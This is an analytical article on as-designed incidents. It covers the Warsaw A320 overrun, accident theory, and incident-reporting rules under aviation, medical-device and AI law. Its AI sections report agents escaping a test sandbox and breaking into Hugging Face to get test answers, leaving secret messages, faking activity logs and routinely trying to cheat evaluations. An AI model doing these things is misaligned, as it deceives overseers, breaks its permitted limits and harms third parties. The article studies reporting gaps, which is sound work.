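# Incidents that are neither malfunction nor attack: how they are investigated, classified and regulated

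## What it means for an incident to be neither malfunction nor attack

When a technical system harms someone, investigators usually look first for a broken part or an attacker. A malfunction occurs when a component or system departs from its specification, the written statement of what it must do and under which conditions. An attack is a harmful event that a person or group deliberately causes, or directs a system to cause. Some harmful events have neither among their main causes. Such events have occurred in aviation, road transport, medicine, financial markets and power grids, and in 2026 they also occurred with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. "As-designed incident" is shorthand for these events and for similar near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

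Such incidents can arise in several ways. The specification may contain a rule that is wrong for the situation, which the system then follows. Components that are each correct may interact badly. Users may do something that the designers did not intend but should have foreseen. Or conditions may fall outside the designers' assumptions, with more water, wind or traffic than they planned for. Engineers of automated road vehicles call much of this "functional insufficiency", meaning a limit of specification or performance that makes a fault-free system unsafe in some conditions. These categories overlap, and one accident can fit all of them.

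### The Warsaw overrun of 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an earth embankment 90 metres beyond it. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), found that the aircraft had been serviceable, and recorded nothing that pointed to sabotage.

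The A320 has three means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway; thrust reversers turn engine thrust forwards; and there are wheel brakes. Spoilers that open too early are dangerous. Airbus, in its magazine *Safety First* (2010), described landings in which they opened during a bounce and the aircraft dropped from a height of 5 to 15 feet. The designers therefore let the devices work only once the computers had evidence that the aircraft was down. In 1993, according to the Polish investigators, the evidence was this:

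- for the spoilers, compression of the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots;
- for the reversers, compression of both shock absorbers, with no alternative;
- for the brakes in their normal mode, wheels on both legs turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

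This logic is hard to establish even from written accounts. Elsewhere in the same report, the Main Commission says the brakes depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots. The aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, agrees with the 80% rule for the brakes but gives a looser condition for spoilers and reversers, requiring only one landing gear leg on the ground and sufficient wheel speed. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the pilots' manual's description into formal diagrams and reported that this helped expose ambiguities and gaps.

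The crew had heard warnings of windshear, an abrupt change of wind along the approach, and had added speed as a precaution. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots extra, while Airbus's allowed only 15. A storm front was crossing the airfield, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots against a permitted maximum of 10, although the tower had reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right. At a height of 50 feet the aircraft was flying at 159 knots, 29 above the reference speed for its weight. The pilot held a slight bank to the right to counter the expected crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The flight recorder registered the left leg on the ground nine seconds later, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining.

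Leyman's figures explain the delay. At 152 knots the wings still carried about 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing each shock absorber took 6.3 tonnes, so the load was enough to compress one but not both. Leyman estimated that even in a landing with level wings, the aircraft would have needed about four seconds to slow down enough to compress both. The wheel-speed conditions were not met either. Standing water covered the runway and three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, so the tyres rode on the water (aquaplaning) and, on Leyman's account, never spun up as they should have. The aircraft was therefore rolling along the runway without meeting any of the conditions for detecting that it had landed, and the crew could not override the lock-out. Once the left leg was down, the spoilers opened fully within two seconds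 and the reversers reached full power within five, but the aircraft still left the runway at 72 knots.

Before the accident inquiry published its report, an Airbus vice-president told The Independent that there was no indication of any design problem, while a Lufthansa spokesman saw no indication of pilot error. The Main Commission concluded that the crew's incorrect decisions and actions caused the accident, and that design features of the aircraft and insufficient information in the manual had affected those actions. The crew had missed the tailwind shown on their displays, and could still have abandoned the landing.

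Leyman, who had earlier connections with Airbus, modelled the landing, changing one factor at a time. His distances are approximate because he estimated some inputs from experience. If the braking devices had worked without delay, the aircraft would have stopped about 2,745 metres from the start of the runway. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, both legs would have compressed promptly and the aircraft would have stopped at 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning, it would have stopped at around 2,350 metres. Any of these changes would have prevented the overrun, and Leyman thought it "not profitable to try to isolate a single item".

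All the descriptions of an as-designed incident fit this landing. The rule used two compressed landing-gear legs as a proxy for being on the ground, and that day the proxy failed. A stiff shock absorber, a conservatively programmed computer and a wet runway together caused a delay that none of them would have caused alone. According to Leyman, the extra speed and the wing-low touchdown were both in line with company practice, so a designer could have expected them. The tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limits.

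Two changes to the aircraft followed, though neither of the official orders requiring them mentions Warsaw. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994) gave operators 18 months to replace the one-stage shock absorbers with two-stage ones, so that the computers would sense the ground sooner. The FAA had proposed this in December 1993, three months before the Polish report came out, and the Airbus bulletin describing the modification is older than the crash. The French civil aviation authority's (DGAC) *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave operators 12 months to switch on a change in the spoiler logic. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority adopted the French order in *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997).

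With phased lift dumping, the spoilers partly open when only one main leg is on the ground, provided the pilot has selected reverse thrust on at least one engine and the other engine's lever is at idle or below. According to the Polish timeline, the Warsaw pilots selected reverse five seconds before the left leg came down, so the spoilers could have begun to open about 400 metres earlier if the right shock absorber had stayed compressed. The Main Commission had instead asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the crew, which neither order contains.

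### Normal accidents and component interaction accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the best-known theory of these accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly and rigidly that operators have no slack to recover. In such systems, small disturbances will occasionally combine to cause an accident, however good the parts and the people are. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

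Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a narrower concept. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, in which every component meets its requirements and the harm comes from how they act together. One of her examples is nearly the reverse of the Warsaw accident. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the expected jolt of the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. Perrow concluded partly that society should give up some technologies. Leveson is more hopeful, arguing that designers can find and constrain dangerous interactions if they stop treating reliable parts as proof of a safe system.

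### Who can recommend, order or punish

Up to four kinds of authority may examine the same event, each asking different questions. A safety investigator asks how to prevent a recurrence and can only make recommendations. Poland's present-day State Commission on Aircraft Accidents Investigation opens its *Final Report, accident 2020/1515, SOCATA MS 893 E-D, D-EGET* (2021) by stating, with reference to European Union law, that it does not apportion blame or liability. It warns that using the report for any purpose other than prevention may lead to wrong conclusions.

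A regulator can issue binding orders. Once the FAA or its French counterpart has issued an airworthiness directive, operators may fly the aircraft only if they comply with it. The regulator does not have to wait for the investigator or agree with other regulators. When a commenter objected that France had ordered no change to the shock absorbers, the FAA answered that its own finding of an unsafe condition was enough. Many regulators can also impose fines, but only for breaking a rule, and an as-designed incident may not involve breaking one.

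A prosecutor asks whether a person or company committed a crime, and brings the charge. A criminal court can then convict and punish, but for most offences conviction requires proof of intent, recklessness or negligence. A civil court decides who must pay for the damage, and can order compensation even if nobody committed a crime and, in some cases, even if the product was exactly what its maker meant to build. None of these answers logically determines the others. The Polish finding that the crew acted incorrectly was not a verdict on the pilots, and the FAA's finding about the shock absorbers did not contradict it.

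### Is the category empty?

Many engineers will object that this category is empty because every supposed member of it has a design fault. They will argue that if a correctly implemented specification sends an aircraft off a runway, the people who wrote the specification made a mistake, and that a mistake in a design document is as much a fault as a crack in a strut. Failing to allow for a use that the designer should have foreseen is also an error. On this view, the Warsaw aircraft had a design fault.

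This seems right as a point about the word "fault", and regulators act accordingly. One party told the FAA that the old shock absorbers did not reduce the A320's airworthiness as long as airlines flew it within its certification standards, but the agency still found an unsafe condition.

The label given to an incident affects which remedy people try. A malfunction is fixed by restoring the system to its specification through inspection, repair or replacement. At Warsaw that would have achieved nothing, because a new shock absorber of the same type would have needed the same 6,300 kg load. In 1994, one commenter wanted the FAA to wait for a cheaper solution and meanwhile require an inspection every 15 months. Inspections find parts that no longer match the design, but here the design itself was the problem. The FAA refused, which cost operators about $19,190 for each of 35 American aircraft.

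The label had a different effect in a later problem with the same spoilers. In some landings the spoilers stayed shut because a pilot had left one thrust lever above idle. In 2008 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, circulated a revision of the pilots' manual that explained the condition more fully, which is the natural remedy for a pilot's slip. By 2010 Airbus had changed the computer so that the spoilers would open even with a lever in the wrong place. The pilots' behaviour was the same, but the manufacturer now treated the slip as something the design had to tolerate rather than something to train away.

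A separate category for incidents that are neither malfunction nor attack has some use, even if a strict taxonomy would class them as design faults. It steers people away from repairing what is not broken. But an incident's label does not determine its remedy. The Polish investigators put the crew first among the causes and still asked Airbus to look at the logic.

### What "as designed" means for a trained AI model

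The A320 computer's behaviour can be checked against its written specification, which required two compressed legs, and the computer did wait for them. A current AI model can't be checked this way, because nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Developers choose data and a training signal, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. "It worked as designed" can then mean that the model did what its developers wrote down (as specified), what training had disposed it to do (as trained), or what its developers wanted (as intended).

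Two small experiments show how what developers intend, what they specify and what training produces can differ. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The developers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for the game's score. The agent found that it could score more by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, even while its boat was on fire and going the wrong way. It behaved as specified and as trained, but not as intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes a case in which the specification matched the intention but training produced something else. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past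 it to the right-hand end.

Whether a model can malfunction at all depends on which meaning of "as designed" the investigator uses. If the standard is the model's training, it can hardly ever malfunction, short of a hardware error or a corrupted file, because whatever it does results from its trained weights. If the standard is its developers' intentions, it malfunctions whenever it does harm they did not want, so no such harm can count as working as designed. A written specification falls between these two standards, and developers now publish such documents, including OpenAI's *Model Spec*, issued since 2024. But these documents describe priorities and judgement in prose, which is far less precise than a specified load of 6,300 kg on each leg, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a given act departed from them. An investigator who writes that a model "worked as designed" has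 not ruled out a malfunction unless the finding also states which of the three standards it uses.

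## Deciding whether the event must be reported

Companies and authorities often have to decide within days whether an event must be reported, long before anyone can say whether the system worked as designed. The legal test they apply, called the reporting threshold, can depend on what happened, such as a death or the loss of an aircraft (an outcome trigger), or on why it happened, such as a component malfunction (a cause trigger). Many laws combine the two, and some of the combinations leave out incidents in which the system worked as designed.

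### Aviation and medical devices

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines reportable events in Annex 13 to its founding convention. An accident is an occurrence during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, and it differs from an accident only in its result.

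Neither definition mentions a malfunction, so both cover events in which the equipment worked as designed. The Warsaw overrun was an accident because two people died. If the A320 had stopped undamaged on the grass, it would most likely have been a serious incident, since ICAO's list of examples includes overruns. Either way, Poland would have had to notify Germany, where the aircraft was registered, and France, where Airbus designed it, without first deciding whether the spoiler logic was a fault. Cause matters mainly when someone may have intended harm. The definition of an accident excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and an investigator who suspects unlawful interference must inform the security authorities.

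The serious-incident test relies on experience. ICAO can list overruns and near collisions as serious incidents because investigators have long known how easily such events end in accidents. AI developers have no comparable experience with agents that leave a test environment.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on medical device reports, 21 CFR Part 803, combines two reporting requirements for manufacturers. The first applies when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, including through malfunction, inadequate design, poor labelling or user error. Suppose a nurse types an extra zero on an infusion pump's confusing keypad, and the pump delivers exactly the dose she entered. If the patient dies, the manufacturer must report the death.

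The second situation is that nobody was seriously hurt, but the device malfunctioned and would be likely to cause death or serious injury if the malfunction happened again. If the nurse notices the extra zero in time, the pump has not malfunctioned, so the manufacturer may have nothing to report, even though the next nurse may not notice. The rule therefore covers harm from devices that worked as designed, but leaves out most near misses with them. How many it leaves out depends on the definition of "malfunction", which includes a failure to "perform as intended" and a failure to live up to claims on the label. A manufacturer that had advertised error-proof programming might therefore have to report the near miss.

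The EU's Medical Device Regulation closes more of this gap by counting use error "due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer as incidents in their own right. It also classes an incident as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so the nurse's narrow escape would probably count as serious.

### The EU AI Act

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act does not follow the device regulation's wording. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four results, either directly or indirectly:

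- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "incident or" seem to cover events without a malfunction, but the Act never defines "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, describes an incident in one paragraph as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Read literally, that would exclude any system that performs as its maker planned. It would exclude, for example, a recruitment tool that has learned from a company's past hiring to reject candidates of certain ethnic groups, and that matches those past decisions as accurately as its documentation promises. Yet the Commission's examples of reportable infringements include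 a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity.

Other paragraphs are broader. The Commission includes "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions and tells readers not to draw a strict line between the two. The more natural reading is that harm is reportable even when the system worked as designed, but a provider who preferred not to report it could quote the sentence about deviation.

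User error is a harder case. The Commission would limit reporting to harm from the intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and would exclude "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could therefore argue about whether it should have expected the mistake before deciding whether to report. The American device rule avoids that argument by naming user error as one of the ways a device contributes to harm.

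The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission wants to match where possible, defines an AI incident more simply, as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Harm from ordinary use therefore counts, even without a malfunction. An event that could lead to harm is an AI hazard. These terms create no legal duty, but the OECD uses them to sort news reports. Its automated monitor labelled an item headed *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) a hazard, because the article mentioned warnings but no actual harm.

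Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because Article 73 binds only providers of these systems, its duties should in practice start when those rules do.

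In January 2026, when the guidance was still a draft, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the guidance assumes one system and one occurrence. One of the paper's examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination, though each algorithm may have done just what its owner wanted. The paper also asked for a channel through which users, researchers and whistleblowers could report, since each provider may see only part of the event.

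The objection is partly right. The Commission's causal test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident, and several systems can each pass that test for the same harm. But if each petrol station could have switched off its algorithm on its own without changing the outcome, none of the algorithms passes. Small harms that add up are a separate problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found no working provision for adding incidents together in either the AI Act or California's law, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to aggregate computer incidents that share a root cause.

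A different duty covers AI agents built on the most capable models. Under Article 55, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, about serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from August 2026. The Act sets no number of days, so it is hard to prove that a report was late. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

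### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable kind, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and people are injured or die as a result.
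2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

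New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI.

Under the American device rule, a serious injury is enough to require a report, whatever its cause. Most of SB 53's categories require both an injury and a particular kind of cause. Someone can therefore die when a system works as designed without the incident being reportable under SB 53. For example, if a user died after a frontier model gave confident but wrong medical advice, the death would not fit these categories, because no one would have stolen the weights, the developer would not have lost control, and the death toll would be far below 50.

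The table compares the thresholds and deadlines. A widespread infringement (third row) is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

| Rule | As-designed event with harm | As-designed near miss | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13 | Reportable if it meets the accident definition | Reportable if an accident was highly probable | With minimum delay |
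| 21 CFR Part 803 | Reportable after death or serious injury | Only if it counts as a malfunction | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably reportable if the harm is on the list | Not reportable | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably reportable if the harm is on the list | Not reportable on the Act's wording | "Without undue delay" |
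| California's SB 53 | Only in categories 2 and 3 | Only in category 4 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 |

Fischer and Presta (2026) give the state deadlines in *AI Goes Off Script*. They concluded at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the states' definition.

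### The Hugging Face intrusion in California

The best-known of those escapes took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

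The first three categories do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear, and Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by completing its test with stolen answers, but might equally have used every available means without hiding anything. They considered the exclusion for evaluations less of an obstacle, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking within a sandbox and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The last element, a material increase in catastrophic risk, seemed to them the hardest to satisfy, because the event was a long way from causing mass casualties.

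The exclusion covers only evaluations meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and it applies only to the fourth category. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the Californian broadcaster KQED, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording does not support this.

In late August, after the hearing, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This evidence of deception strengthens the case on the first element of the threshold but adds little on the last. The threshold also has a practical weakness, because a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, and in this case outside investigators needed weeks of privileged access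 to find out.

SB 53 has one other reporting requirement through which California might have learned of the event. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the state's page on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. But these summaries need not describe particular events. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law.

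### The same intrusion in Europe

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta doubt that it was, because the intrusion caused none of the four results listed in Article 3(49). Nobody died or fell ill, no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption, and there was no clear infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. As a counterargument, they cite Commission guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the guidelines are not binding, and it is hard to see how they could add a fifth result to a closed list in the Act.

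A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the event outside the reporting regime, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, while Article 55 applies to models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that independent investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified operations.

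The Commission has given two different answers. In September it told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October an official told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the statement and says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

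On the first answer, the exemption might never have protected OpenAI. On the second, it protected OpenAI until the agents got out. Neither answer follows easily from the text. The exception for real-world testing does not support the second answer, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is not a trial. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is a good reason for the Act to cover such events, but it does not show that the current wording covers them.

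Küsters's argument also has a gap, because the exemption for work before release may cover only one of the two models involved. OpenAI says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. OpenAI could reply that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol with its safety filters switched off, a version no customer could buy, but the Act does not say whether such a version counts as a different model.

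European data protection law is much easier to apply. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), concludes that the duty to report is the same whether or not there is a human attacker. But this duty falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the intruders had reached personal data, that organisation would have been Hugging Face. It did not know whose agents had broken in when it disclosed the attack. It could have reported the breach without knowing this, but the authority would not then have learned of the test that led to it.

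### Should near misses be reportable?

According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses. The strongest argument for such a duty is that regulators could act before anyone is hurt. The European Commission lists early warning as the first purpose of its reporting rules, but Article 3(49) requires a report only after harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments would learn little new from reports of mass casualties. Developers are often the only ones who can see a near miss, but they have the least reason to publicise it. They have been slow to report even actual intrusions. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox.

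The main argument against requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. The Commission defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to spare authorities reports that require no action. AI agents could generate a very large number of reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, and if each attempt were a near miss, developers would be reporting constantly. Finding the important cases also takes a lot of work. Hardwareluxx reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion and identified three incidents. Küsters doubts that monitoring models' written reasoning would help much, because a warning sign that appears across millions of runs is useless as an alarm.

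A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage safety work. Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer required to report only what its risk assessments uncover has a reason to run fewer or less rigorous assessments. They would counter this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting developers combine and anonymise reports. They also suggest periodic reports for most events, and a brief notice when a full report would hinder efforts to contain the problem. The Commission already accepts an incomplete first report under Article 73, and it does not treat an Article 55 report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

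These measures reduce the burden of each report, but lawmakers would still have to define a near miss. Gomez and colleagues tried their eight-part test on ten incidents. One involved an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which outsiders could enter in under three minutes. It met their near-miss criterion because it had caused little harm but could have caused severe harm. A near-miss rule still requires some evidence of what the AI system did. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet the criterion, because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part.

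Gomez and colleagues also propose a short list of events that would trigger escalation before any harm occurs: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. The regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues likewise left intent out of their criteria, because the people who first assess an incident can rarely determine it.

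A short list of reportable events seems more workable than a duty to report every near miss, but its terms would have to describe things a developer can observe. Arnold and Llerena object that "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove, and propose that they be sufficient but not necessary for a report. A model's unauthorised access to a computer outside its test environment is much easier to establish. If that had been the trigger, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as it traced the attack to its own test, without first deciding whether its agents had been deceptive.

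## Ruling out an attack and a broken part

Investigators usually start without knowing whether an incident was a malfunction, an attack or neither. To conclude that it was neither, they need evidence of how working components produced the harm without anyone wanting it. Failing to find a fault or a culprit is not enough, because the broken part may be at the bottom of the sea, or an intruder may have erased the logs.

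### Evidence that separates a fault from an attack

To find a fault, investigators recover the equipment and compare it with its specification. They have to check settings as well as hardware. For example, a protection relay disconnects a power plant when the voltage gets too high. The owner can set a working relay to disconnect the plant at a voltage where the rules require it to stay connected, and a bench test would find nothing wrong.

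Investigators can also replay the recorded inputs through an identical unit or a simulation. If the outputs match the recording, the incident can be explained without a broken part. Leyman did roughly this by calculation for the Warsaw landing, finding that speed and load were enough to explain why working shock absorbers stayed uncompressed. A match does not rule out an attack, because forged sensor readings would also reproduce the recorded outputs. Investigators therefore have to compare the inputs with independent measurements. Replay is less conclusive for AI agents, which may act differently when they receive the same input twice.

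Access and network logs record who logged in, from where, and which commands followed. Investigators look for a login that matches no employee, or a command that no operator gave. These records can show that someone or something got in, but they show little about why. In July 2026 Hugging Face had good evidence of an intruder, but could not have learned from it that no person had ordered the intrusion. Investigators therefore search separately for a person with intent, looking for motive, preparation, a claim of responsibility or an unexplained profit. Failing to find such a person proves little, since saboteurs often keep quiet.

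These tests can give conflicting results. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, laboratories found traces of explosives on a few pieces of wreckage. But the metal had none of the pitting that a bomb leaves. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. It thought the traces might have come from troops the aircraft had once carried, or from a training exercise for sniffer dogs.

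### When safety investigators and the police need the same evidence

ICAO's Annex 13 requires investigators who suspect unlawful interference, such as sabotage or hijacking, to alert the security authorities immediately, but the safety inquiry can continue.

American law also settles who is in charge. Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the safety board normally has priority over other federal agencies. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act, the board must give priority to the FBI but may continue its own investigation. If a federal law enforcement agency only suspects such an act, the board keeps its priority but must help preserve the evidence. Congress added these provisions in 2000, after the board and the FBI spent 16 months working on the same TWA wreckage.

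Running both inquiries at once has advantages. The police can search premises, seize equipment and record who has handled each item. Safety investigators have engineers who can recognise a failing part, which may save the police from investigating a bombing that did not happen. But pilots and engineers talk less freely if a prosecutor may read what they said. Annex 13 therefore protects witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the damage to future investigations. Prosecutors worry that safety investigators may publish findings while a suspect is still at large, or take apart an exhibit in a test that cannot be repeated. Sharing the physical evidence, agreeing on destructive tests beforehand and keeping the interviews separate would avoid most of these problems.

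### The search for a cyberattack after the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in some regions of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Many people suspected a cyberattack. The next day Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. That same day José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's National Court, opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage and gave Red Eléctrica and the intelligence service's cryptology centre ten days to report.

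On 30 April the government set up a committee with two groups, one for cybersecurity and one for the operation of the grid. In the cybersecurity group, according to the report published by the Gobierno de España, six rapid-reaction teams collected about 133 GB of data and examined remote access, firewalls, malware protection and activity logs. Analysts checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses against databases of known threats. They also studied documented attacks on other countries' grids so the teams would know which traces to look for. They watched forums where hackers claim responsibility for attacks or sell stolen data, and found no relevant claim.

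In June the Spanish government announced that a cyberattack had not caused the blackout, Babel reported. The European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, set up its own expert panel. In October the association's chair, Damián Cortinas, said nothing in the panel's findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia.

The clean result is much stronger evidence against an attacker seizing central control than against one tampering with a single solar farm. The committee planned to inspect Red Eléctrica and the power companies' control centres on site, but to check the plants only from documents and from data requested through the control centres. Yet the disconnections that brought down the grid began at the plants. Participation was voluntary, some sites lacked monitoring equipment, and some of the information never arrived.

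The physical evidence makes up for much of this. The voltages explain why plants disconnected, without any false command. A speaker in Spain's Congress of Deputies also pointed out that some of the plants that disconnected in the first seconds had done so six days earlier, on 22 April, when the voltage was also high. This suggests a standing weakness in those plants rather than an intervention on the day. But someone could have secretly lowered the plants' relay settings weeks before, and only a history of the settings could rule that out.

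### How the voltage got out of control

ENTSO-E's expert panel had 49 members and a mandate under EU law. It published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report, with accompanying slides, in March 2026. The slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), name no single root cause and assign no liability.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors (a type of coil) can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. When they cut production, they absorbed less reactive power just as the lines, now more lightly loaded, were producing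 more.

Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. The table combines ENTSO-E's times with Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

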